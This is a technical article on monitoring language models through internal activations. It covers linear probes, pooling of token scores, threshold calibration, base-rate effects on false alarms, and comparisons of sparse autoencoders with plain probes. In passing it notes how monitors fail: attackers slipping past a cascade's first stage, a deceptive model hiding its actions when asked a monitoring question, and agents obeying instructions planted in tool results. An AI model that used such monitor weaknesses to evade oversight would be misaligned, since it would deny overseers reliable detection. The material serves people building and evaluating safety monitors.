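# Monitoring language models through their internal features for truth, factuality and intent

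## What a concept monitor is and how it raises an alarm

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them through dozens of steps, and turns the result back into text. Some patterns in the numbers vary with abstract properties of what the model is processing, such as whether a statement is true, whether a claim is supported by facts, or whether a request is meant to cause harm. A concept monitor is a small classifier that detects one such pattern while the model runs, together with a rule that turns its score into an alarm. Depending on the rule, the alarm may stop the answer, send the exchange to a slower but better checker, or add a log entry for a person to review later.

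Concept monitors are appealing because they can act early and add very little computation. The numbers they read exist before the model starts writing its answer. Much of the difficulty is in raising the alarm. A score that separates harmful from harmless examples well in a test can still overwhelm the monitor's operator with false alarms on real traffic, for reasons that are mostly arithmetical and apply to any concept.

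### Tokens, layers and activations

A model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network reworks each token's list separately. Both add their results to a running sum called the residual stream. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), a paper on running classifiers inside live systems, describes this stream as the standard place to take a reading.

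An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. A 500-token prompt produces 500 activations at every layer, each with perhaps several thousand numbers. Attention carries information forward, so the activation at the last word of a question depends on the whole question. A reading there can reflect what the question is about as well as its last word.

It helps to think of an activation as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. A feature, in the sense that matters here, is a pattern in the activations that varies with some concept, and researchers often treat it as a direction in this space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a homely illustration: a point can lie far along the directions for "pyramid", "peak" and "Matterhorn" all at once. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026)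 writes the same idea as a sum. If the concepts in play are C₁ to Cₙ, and each has its own vector cᵢ, then the activation is

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.

The idea that models represent features as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. It goes back to word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gave nearly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if one direction stood for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, since some models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral. The weak version has many supporting cases, but success with one concept in one layer of one model is weak evidence that the same method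 will work for another concept or model. The best-known theoretical arguments for linear structure also cover only the last layer, while monitors often read the middle layers.

Lee and colleagues recount an experiment that shows how much accuracy depends on choosing the right concept. Researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and looked for a direction that distinguished black pieces from white, which gave 62 to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when they looked instead for a direction that distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's. The model already contained the information, but in a form that did not match the researchers' first labels.

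### The linear probe

If a concept has a direction, measuring it takes one short calculation. A probe is a small classifier that developers train on a model's activations to predict whether a concept is present, and the simplest kind, the linear probe, computes

p = σ(w·h + b).

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a number that shifts the result up or down. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds the results, which measures how far the point lies along the direction w. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts the total, w·h + b, into a number between 0 and 1. For example, if a toy activation is h = (2, 1) and the probe has w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and p is about 0.82. A real probe does the same with thousands of numbers. Developers find w and b by fitting them to labelled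 examples.

The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed h to produce its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives the calculation for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. A probe that uses every layer needs one multiplication and one addition per number, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. For a probe on a single layer, the ratio is nearly a million.

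The formula leaves out the work of getting the activations. Commercial systems process many users' requests in one batch, and the rows of the batch change from step to step, so the software must keep track of which row belongs to which conversation. Khatri's library does this and can run a probe inline or asynchronously. With an inline probe, the model waits for the probe's result, which can end the request. An asynchronous probe works from a queue while the answer continues at full speed, and by default it loses data if it falls behind. Operators of an inline probe must also decide whether the answer should continue or stop when the probe fails, for example by taking too long. Even when the probe responds promptly, Khatri warns operators using vLLM, a widely used serving engine, to expect at least one more token after the one that triggered the alarm.

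### How it differs from other ways of watching a model

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* lists what an overseer can look at as an agent's actions, outputs, activations and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) observes in its account of current oversight that developers combine them.

A text classifier takes only text as input. Llama Guard, for example, is a language model that sorts prompts and replies by a list of hazards. Such a classifier works with any model, even one that its operator can reach only over the internet. A concept monitor needs access to the model's internal activations, and it is specific to the model whose activations its developers used.

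*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) argues that an ideal text classifier could do at least as well as any probe. When the model's weights are fixed, its activation is a function of the text it has processed, so a classifier with the same text and unlimited computing power could recompute that activation. No such classifier exists, and an outsider without the weights could not do the recomputing. A probe is useful because it reads the results of work the model has already done, which takes less computation than any comparable text classifier needs. A high score does not prove that the probe has uncovered a hidden intention.

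Chain-of-thought monitors also read text, but this text may include the model's plan before the model acts on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends investing in this method while conceding that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. A concept monitor does not need the model to write down its reasoning, but it does depend on human-interpretable internal representations, which AISI counts among the properties of today's systems that may not last.

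A monitor reads the activation without changing it, while steering uses the same directions to add or remove a feature and see how the output changes. In the best-known demonstration, researchers at Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model's answers drifted towards the bridge. According to *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a probe that predicts well shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but only an intervention that changes behaviour shows that the model uses it. Prediction may be enough for an alarm, which can work by detecting a sign of a problem rather than its cause.

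### Scores, thresholds and rare events

A probe produces a number, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before anything happens. That cut-off is the threshold. Once it is in place, four quantities describe the alarm:

- Recall is the share of real cases that the monitor flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are real.
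- Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all traffic that is harmful to begin with.

Lowering the threshold raises recall and the false-positive rate together. To compare probes without settling on a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate. It has a simpler reading, which Gao writes as

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

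where S⁺ is the score of a random positive case and S⁻ that of a random negative one. It is the chance that the positive case scores higher, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The monitor catches 90 of the harmful exchanges, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of the 10,089 alarms are real, so if the service blocks the user after each alarm, it will block about 111 innocent people for every guilty one.

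The general formula, which Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, use for their own detectors, is

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F),

with π for prevalence, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate. When π is tiny, F controls nearly everything. To make half the alarms real in the example above, the monitor would have to bring its false-positive rate down from 1% to about 0.009%. Improving recall from 90% to 100% would hardly register.

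Security engineers met this problem long ago. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms limit detectors of computer break-ins more than missed attacks do. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) shows the same problem in defences against AI-assisted fraud. If a defence stops 90% of attacks with a 1% false-positive rate, and one interaction in a hundred is an attack, its precision is 47.6%. If attacks become ten times rarer, the false-positive rate must also be ten times lower to keep the same precision. The paper suggests, among other things, checking only at high-stakes points such as large transfers, where attacks make up a larger share of the traffic.

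AUROC does not reflect any of this because it does not depend on prevalence. It also averages over every pairing of a harmful request with a harmless one, while the alarm depends on the few harmless requests that score highest. For example, a probe for dangerous chemistry might score every harmful request above 99% of harmless ones but below the remaining 1%, say students' homework on toxic compounds. Its AUROC would be 0.99, yet any threshold low enough to catch even one harmful request would also flag all of the homework, which again means 9,999 false alarms in the million exchanges above.

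A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many cases or raise mostly false alerts. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a probe with a mean AUROC above 0.95 on development data. At a 1% false-positive rate on test data, the best probe found 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model tried as a monitor found only 55%. Abbasi and colleagues built detectors that use records of an agent's tool calls instead of activations. For an AUROC of 0.879, they calculated that precision would be 0.076 if 2% of sessions were under attack, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. Changing only the share of tricky harmless sessions moved the precision between 0.039 and 0.117.

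Gao tested a probe that predicted whether an AI agent would obey instructions an attacker had planted in a tool result the agent had just received. The probe's AUROC was 0.922. Gao then used a threshold fixed in advance, meant to allow false alarms on 5% of the safe cases. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. With only 38 cases, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set beforehand, the detection rate of zero is a rough estimate, but it is still much lower than an AUROC of 0.922 would suggest.

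Three papers use or recommend better summaries of performance. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend plotting precision against recall when positives are scarce. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as monitors, reports precision on the assumption that 8% of cases are bad. Its target is at least 70% precision with no more than a quarter of the bad cases missed, and no model tested met both requirements. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, keep the area under the ROC curve but stretch the low end of the false-positive scale, so that rates between 0.1% and 10% determine the result.

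Calibration is a separate property. A probe is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 are real. Calibration depends on the data as well as the probe, and it is lost when prevalence changes. Training sets often contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. Suppose that on such a set a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance of harm, or odds of nine to one. In traffic where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999, and the same evidence raises them only to 9 to 9,999. The probe still outputs 0.9, but the true probability is about 0.0009.

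### Adding a second reader

The 10,089 alarms in the example can go to a better checker that uses more compute, such as a large language model instructed to judge the exchange, instead of straight to a user or a human reviewer. Engineers call this a cascade, in which a monitor that uses little compute checks all the traffic and passes on the suspicious part.

Suppose the second reader has 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate on what it receives, and that its errors are independent of the probe's. Of the 90 harmful exchanges it confirms about 86. Of the 9,999 false alarms it lets through 200. About 30% of the final alarms are now real, up from under 1%, and the expensive reader has looked at only 1% of the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues write the cost for harmless traffic as

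total cost = cost of stage one + f × cost of stage two,

where f is the fraction of harmless exchanges that pass the first filter. With f at 0.01 the first stage can afford to be rather trigger-happy, because its mistakes cost computing time and nobody's patience. Companies have built their deployed systems on this principle.

This estimate depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the language model also tends to misjudge the homework questions that the probe wrongly flags, the language model's false-positive rate on this selected pile will be well above 2%. At 20%, some 2,000 false alarms would remain and only 4% of alarms would be real. Some evidence suggests that probes and text classifiers fail on different cases. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, found that their errors were uncorrelated. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compared rankings of several thousand attempts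 to break a model's safeguards, and found that a probe agreed less with a text classifier than two text classifiers agreed with each other. This lower agreement is encouraging but doesn't establish independence, and the two seem most likely to err together on harmless requests that look dangerous.

A cascade also cannot catch harmful exchanges that the probe missed. In the example, the ten that scored too low never reach the second stage, and final recall drops from 90% to about 86%. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an attacker who learns to avoid triggering the first stage does not need to defeat the second.

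Some designs use two thresholds. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind accept the probe's verdict when its score is very low or very high and use the language model only for scores in between. McKenzie and colleagues send the language model the exchanges whose probe scores are closest to the median, then average its score with the probe's. Both schemes reserve the language model for cases where the probe is unsure. They suit a probe whose extreme scores are reliable, and the homework example shows that this needs checking.

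### From token scores to one score for a conversation

A linear probe gives a score for each token, and a long conversation has thousands of tokens. The single score per exchange described so far comes from combining these token scores, which is called pooling. The choice of pooling method can matter more than anything else about the probe.

The obvious way to combine token scores is to take their mean, which works when the evidence is spread throughout the text. McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging recognised high-stakes conversations well, as did two variants that give some tokens more weight than others, while using the last token alone did poorly. But the mean dilutes evidence that is confined to a few tokens. If 20 tokens of a request score 0.95 and every other token scores 0.05, the mean is 0.5 in a message of 40 tokens. In a document of 10,000 tokens it is 0.052, barely distinguishable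 from the mean for a document with nothing wrong in it.

Taking the maximum solves dilution, since one high-scoring token is enough however much text surrounds it. It fails in the opposite direction. Suppose that each harmless token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing the threshold by accident, and that tokens err independently. The chance that a harmless text of n tokens triggers at least one alarm is

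1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

The chance of at least one false alarm is 1% for a text of 100 tokens, almost 10% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000. To keep it to 1% for the 10,000-token text, the false-alarm rate per token would have to stay under about one in a million.

In real text, a probe's errors are not independent, because a passage that confuses it at one word will probably confuse it at the next. Clustered errors cause false alarms in fewer texts than the same number of errors spread evenly. Gao gives bounds that hold whatever the dependence between readings. If each of n readings has a false-alarm chance p, the chance of a false alarm somewhere in the text is at least p and at most np, capped at 1. For the 10,000-token text, that range runs from 0.01% to 100%, so the actual rate has to be measured on long texts.

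False alarms also compound across attempts. An agent may try one task several times, and the person who handles the alarms cares about the task as a whole. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent attempts give a harmless task about a 40% chance of setting off the monitor.

A rolling mean is the usual compromise. The monitor averages the scores within a short window, slides the window along the text, and takes the highest average. Suppose the raw scores, before the sigmoid, are −4 for ordinary tokens and 8 for one stray token. A window of ten tokens that includes the stray one averages −2.8, which doesn't raise an alarm. Ten consecutive tokens at 3 average 3, which does. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a window of 16 tokens in training to stop a lone spike from getting a whole exchange flagged. Choosing the window's length means guessing how long the incriminating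 passage will be. Kramár and colleagues chose 10 tokens, and McKenzie and colleagues chose 40.

An exponential moving average does nearly the same job with less memory. At each token the monitor updates a single running number,

Eₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)Eₜ₋₁,

where sₜ is the new score and α sets how quickly old scores fade. With α at 0.5, the value Cunningham and colleagues used, a single token scoring 1 after a stretch of zeros lifts the average to 0.5, a second to 0.75 and a third to 0.875. The highest value along the way becomes the score for the text.

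Kramár and colleagues tested these choices on requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts and set the thresholds on short prompts too. They then tested the probes on very long prompts, where an attack request might appear alongside several repositories of ordinary code. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines its token scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
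|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Exponential moving average, then highest value | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Maximum, on a probe trained with weighted averaging | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Maximum, in training and in use, with 20 sets of weights | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Weighted rolling mean, then highest value | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The mean-pooled probe is close to useless on long attacks, though it missed only 14% of short ones. The two maximum probes caught every long attack but raised too many false alarms to be usable. Length doesn't fully explain these results, since the probes differ in other ways and none of the five had been trained on long prompts. Another probe in the same study, which also took a maximum but was trained with rolling windows, flagged under 2% of the long harmless prompts and missed under 2% of the attacks. So the maximum can work if training has already reduced the stray peaks that it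 would otherwise pick out.

### Setting the threshold

Since the operator pays for false alarms by the conversation, the threshold has to come from whole conversations as well. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a simple procedure, which they tried mainly on scores from separate checking models and which would apply equally to a probe. They define a false alarm as any crossing of the threshold, at any step, in a sequence that is in fact safe. Then they run the monitor over a set of n safe sequences and choose the most sensitive threshold for which

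(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where k is the number of sequences that set off an alarm and ε is the false-alarm rate the operator will accept. With 999 harmless conversations and a target of 1%, at most nine may trigger. The rule then keeps the false-alarm rate within the target on average over possible calibration sets. In their experiments it held its own against more elaborate statistical tests and tended to raise the alarm earlier.

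A guarantee that holds on average still allows an unlucky calibration set to produce a bad threshold. Gao asks for 95% confidence in the particular threshold chosen, and derives the minimum number of harmless cases this takes. The cases must be independent, so ten attempts at the same task do not count as ten cases. If the true false-alarm rate at some threshold were α, the chance that m harmless cases would all stay below that threshold would be (1 − α)ᵐ, and m must be large enough to bring this under 5%. That takes 59 cases for a false-alarm rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and about 3,000 for 0.1%, and a service with rare harms needs an even lower rate.

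Both procedures assume that future traffic resembles the calibration data. In Gao's experiment with the planted instructions, thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates between 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases.

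## How the feature for a concept is found

A linear probe uses a list of weights that determines which concept it detects. Methods for choosing these weights range from a single subtraction to training two extra language models. When developers know which concept they want and have labelled examples of it, the simple methods work about as well as any other. Methods that need no labels are mainly useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for.

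### Difference of means

Suppose developers want a feature for truth. They collect some true statements and some false ones, run each through the model, and save the activation at one layer and one token. They then average the activations in each group and subtract:

w = (mean activation of true statements) − (mean activation of false statements).

In a two-dimensional example, the true statements have activations (2, 1), (3, 0) and (4, 2), which average (3, 1). The false ones have (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 2), which average (0, 1). The difference between the averages is w = (3, 0). The score of an activation is w·h, which here is three times its first number. The true statements score 6, 9 and 12, and the false ones 0, 3 and −3. The group means score 9 and 0, so the threshold halfway between them is 4.5. A new statement at (2.5, −1) scores 7.5, so the probe classifies it as true. Another at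 (1, 4) scores 3, so the probe classifies it as false. Its large second number doesn't affect the score because the two groups have the same average there.

The subtraction picks up every average difference between the groups, including unintended ones. If the true statements happen to be longer, w will partly measure length. The usual remedy is to use contrastive pairs, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". The two inputs in a pair differ as little as possible apart from the concept, and whatever they share cancels out.

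Good pairs are harder to write for abstract concepts. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built pairs for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They used sentences from old books as templates and had a language model write two new sentences from each, one with the concept and one without. In one pair for ambition, a character announces "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and another posts "I need the followers to see this". A separately prompted model then relabelled every sentence, and the researchers kept only the pairs whose sentences got opposite labels, which left between 8,296 and 15,350 sentences per concept. The first sentence in the ambition pair also has a number and a deadline that the second lacks, and a probe could learn from that difference if enough pairs shared it.

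The same paper describes two checks on whether a probe detects something the model already represents. One is to train the probe on shuffled labels or scrambled text and test it on the real examples. If it still does well, its accuracy isn't evidence that the model represents the concept. The other is to limit how much the probe can learn by giving it fewer weights. In the paper's experiments, probes with fewer than 80 weights still had good accuracy, although an activation in one of the models had 4,096 numbers.

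### Logistic regression

Difference of means uses only the centre of each group, which can mislead when the points are spread out. Suppose an irrelevant property, such as the length of a statement, raises both numbers in the activation by the same amount. The true statements are now at (1, 0), (3, 2) and (5, 4), and the false ones at (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4). The difference of means is (1, 0), and the halfway threshold of 2.5 misclassifies two of the six statements. The direction (1, −1) subtracts the effect of length, so every true statement scores 1 and every false one scores 0.

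Logistic regression can find this direction because it fits the weights to individual examples. With yᵢ equal to 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, and pᵢ the probe's output, it minimises

−(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖².

Confident mistakes increase the sum sharply. A positive example adds 0.11 when the probe's output is 0.9, but 2.3 when it is 0.1. The last term keeps the weights small, and λ sets how strongly it does so. Without this term the probe would fit noise, because an activation may have thousands of numbers while the training set has only a few hundred examples. When there are more numbers than examples, some direction will perfectly separate the positive examples from the negative ones under almost any labelling, even a random one.

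In practice, difference of means and linear probes often perform about equally well. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared a dozen ways of detecting concepts in two of Google's open Gemma models. They used 500 concepts at each of four layers, with 144 training texts per concept. The test texts included negative examples that used a word connected with the concept in a different sense. The mean AUROC was 0.942 for difference of means and 0.940 for a linear probe, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

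The two directions perform differently when used for steering, though. The researchers had a language model rate the steered output from 0 to 2, and difference of means scored 0.239 while the linear probe scored 0.098. Asking the model to include the concept scored 0.894, which suggests that a direction can be nearly useless for changing what the model does even if it detects the concept very well.

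### The choice of layer and token

Developers usually train a probe at several layers and keep the one that does best on held-out examples. Very early layers are poor candidates. Abdelwahab and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy was close to guessing at the input to the first layer, where the last token's numbers don't yet reflect the words before it. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) got their best results about three-quarters of the way through a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

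The last token is a natural place to look for a concept because its activations can reflect all the earlier text. Tillman and Mossing found that averaging the activations across a passage worked substantially worse than using the last token. McKenzie and colleagues had found that averaging worked better for high-stakes conversations. The better method seems to depend on how a concept is spread through the text, so developers have to test both for each concept.

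Another option is to make the last token more informative. Tillman and Mossing appended a question to the passage, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and trained a probe on the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer. They call this prompted probing. The question makes the model more likely to gather the relevant information at that token. The method requires an extra pass through the text, but a developer who puts the question at the end can reuse most of that pass for several concepts.

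They tested the method on passages containing harassment or violence, on right and wrong answers to factual questions, and on film reviews. Prompted probing generally needed the fewest labelled examples. With enough training data, probes also outperformed the model's own yes-or-no answer to the monitoring question, by the widest margin on factual errors. The researchers warn that if the monitored model is used as its own judge and is deceptive, the monitoring question might prompt it to hide what it had done. A plain probe avoids this risk because it adds no text for the model to react to.

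### Searching for a direction without labels

Labels are sometimes unavailable, and for questions that people can't answer they may be unreliable. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used a rule of logic in place of labels. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, so the probabilities a probe gives them should add up to 1. Write x⁺ for the statement and x⁻ for its negation. The method searches for the weights that minimise the average over many pairs of

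[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to every statement, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero. If the probe gives 0.9 to a statement and 0.2 to its negation, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0.25.

Before the search, the method subtracts the statements' average activation from each statement's activation, and does the same for the negations. This removes the most obvious difference between the two groups, the wording of the negation. After the search, the score for a pair is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). When the two probabilities in each pair add up to 1, replacing every p with 1 − p leaves the loss unchanged, so someone has to determine separately which end of the direction stands for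 "true". Other properties that flip between a statement and its negation can also satisfy the loss, which is the main objection to treating the result as a measure of truth.

A related method, linear artificial tomography, takes the differences between pairs of activations and finds the direction along which they vary most. It has done poorly in recent comparisons. Its mean AUROC in Wu and colleagues' benchmark was 0.712, and Tillman and Mossing found that it never beat simply asking the model. The earlier example with statement length suggests why. Those six points vary most along (1, 1), the direction of the irrelevant property, and the method has no way to rule that direction out.

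### Sparse autoencoders

The methods above look for one concept at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of features from unlabelled activations, and someone then works out what each feature represents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises the hypothesis behind SAEs, which is that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features must overlap, but only a few are active at a time.

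*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) gives the simplest form of the network. An encoder turns the activation h into a long list of feature strengths f, and a decoder turns f back into an approximation ĥ:

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ), ĥ = W_d f + b_d.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction, so the decoder adds up directions in proportion to their strengths. Training minimises

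‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|.

The first term measures how badly the SAE reproduces the activation, and the second is a penalty for using features. Suppose the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The SAE can rebuild it exactly from 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, with a penalty of 7λ, or from 5 of the third direction alone, with a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours the single feature. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features. Tillman and Mossing trained one of this kind, with a dictionary of about 512,000 features, of which it kept 64 per token. They trained it on 136 billion tokens of text and then on conversations.

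Training produces features without labels. Researchers usually label a feature by showing a language model the texts on which the feature is strongest and asking for a description. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*, describe how their team at Google DeepMind checks these labels. A language model uses the description to predict how strong the feature will be on new texts, and the researchers compare its predictions with the real values. Wrong labels are common enough to cause trouble. For example, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 but had the automatic description "names of researchers and scientific authors".

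Labelled examples allow a more direct match. Kantamneni and colleagues compute, for each feature i,

dᵢ = |mean of fᵢ over positive examples − mean of fᵢ over negative examples|,

which is difference of means again, applied one feature at a time. They keep the k features with the largest dᵢ, where k is typically 16 or 128, and train a logistic regression on those alone. Wu and colleagues instead chose the single feature with the highest AUROC on the training texts. Their results show how much the match matters. Features chosen by their automatic descriptions had a mean AUROC of 0.695, and features chosen with the 144 labelled texts reached 0.917. But a developer with 144 labelled texts can also take the difference of means, which scored 0.942 without a dictionary.

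### Probes that combine tokens or layers

A linear probe at one token can miss evidence that sits elsewhere in the text. An attention probe learns which tokens to read along with what to look for. It has two lists of weights, q and v, and computes

score = Σₜ aₜ (v·hₜ), where aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ).

The product v·hₜ is the evidence at token t, as in a linear probe, and aₜ is the share of attention that token gets. If three tokens have evidence −1, −1 and 4, and q·h is 0 for the first two and 3 for the last, the last token gets about 91% of the attention. The score is then roughly 3.5, compared with 0.67 for a plain average.

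The shares must add up to 1, so long texts are a problem here too. If the same incriminating token is among 1,000 ordinary ones, its share drops to 2% and the score falls to −0.9. Kramár and colleagues found that this weighting also raised too many alarms on long texts. One of their replacements uses several such readers, takes the highest value of v·hₜ in the text for each, and adds these values up.

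Other probes combine layers. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, train a predictor called a recursive feature machine at every layer. It predicts the label of a new activation from the labels of the training activations, with nearby ones counting more. The similarity of two activations x and z is

K(x, z) = exp(−(1/s) √((x − z)ᵀ M (x − z))),

where s sets how quickly similarity fades and the matrix M sets how much each direction counts towards distance. At the start all directions count equally. After fitting the predictor f, the method works out how much its output would change if each number in the activation changed slightly. That list of sensitivities is the gradient ∇f. It then averages over the n training examples to get a new matrix,

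M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ,

and fits again. If the prediction depends only on the first number in the activation, the new M ignores all the others. After a few rounds, the directions that carry most weight in M serve as the concept's features at that layer. A second predictor takes the scores along these directions from all the layers and makes the final decision.

The method can represent concepts that need a curved boundary or several directions, but the paper's tests on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, suggest that combining layers matters more. The table gives accuracy at detecting invented content. For the middle column, the researchers took directions learned from question answering and applied them to other kinds of text.

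| Detector | Question answering | Transfer to other text | Text with marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, best single layer | 92.0% | 78.6% | 62.6% |
| Recursive feature machine, best single layer | 91.6% | 82.0% | 63.9% |
| Linear regression, all layers | 92.9% | 84.0% | 66.1% |
| Recursive feature machines at all layers, combined by linear regression | 93.7% | 84.6% | 68.4% |

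On the transfer task, combining layers raised the accuracy of ordinary linear regression by 5.4 points, and using recursive feature machines at each layer added another 0.6. The figures in the last column vary by about four points between random splits of the data, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

An SAE takes far more compute to train than a probe, so developers need to know what it adds. This is hard to learn by inspecting the features, because nobody has a list of the concepts a model really uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls this lack of ground truth a critical challenge. In 2025 several teams instead tested whether SAE features make better detectors.

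Wu and colleagues' benchmark gives the broadest comparison.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Language model asked to rate the text | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 |
| Word counts, with no activations | 0.914 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 |

Word counts did almost as well as the best methods. A language model had written the positive texts with instructions to include the concept, and most of them could evidently be identified by their wording. The benchmark therefore shows that descriptions are a bad way to choose SAE features, but it provides weaker evidence about concepts that don't depend on vocabulary. The concepts came from the SAEs' lists of descriptions, which should, if anything, have favoured the SAEs.

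Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes improve on standard methods, using 113 existing datasets with tasks from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. They simulated a practitioner who tries five standard methods on each task and keeps the one that does best on validation data, then added SAE probes as an extra option. With plenty of data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result on new data got slightly worse. Adding SAE probes also gave no advantage when training data was limited or one class was rare. For data with some corrupted labels, the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and it did no better.

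SAE probes also tended to do worse when the test data differed from the training data. In one task, a single SAE feature recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English text. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on a French translation because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

In the Google DeepMind study, Smith and colleagues tested probes for whether a user's request is meant to cause harm. They had expected a probe built on a few SAE features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary linear probe, since it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. They trained on 4,046 requests, many of them disguised to get past a model's safeguards, and tested on 3,850 from other sources with other disguises. The linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. Single SAE features couldn't fit even the training data, and combinations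 of about 20 did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on the new ones. Further training of the SAE on conversations closed about half the gap.

One cause was that the SAE lost information when reconstructing activations. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on these reconstructions instead of the original activations, performance dropped by 0.002 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The SAE reproduces most of an activation but apparently omits some of the information a probe needs to generalise. The team also suggested that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features. After this work and similar results elsewhere, they gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

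Tillman and Mossing got more favourable results, with SAE probes that beat plain last-token probes on most tasks and roughly matched prompted probing when training data was plentiful. They took each feature's maximum over the whole passage, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues mostly read only the last token. Maximum pooling suits SAE features, which are zero on most tokens and have meaningful peaks, but it helps little with raw activations, whose individual values have no particular meaning.

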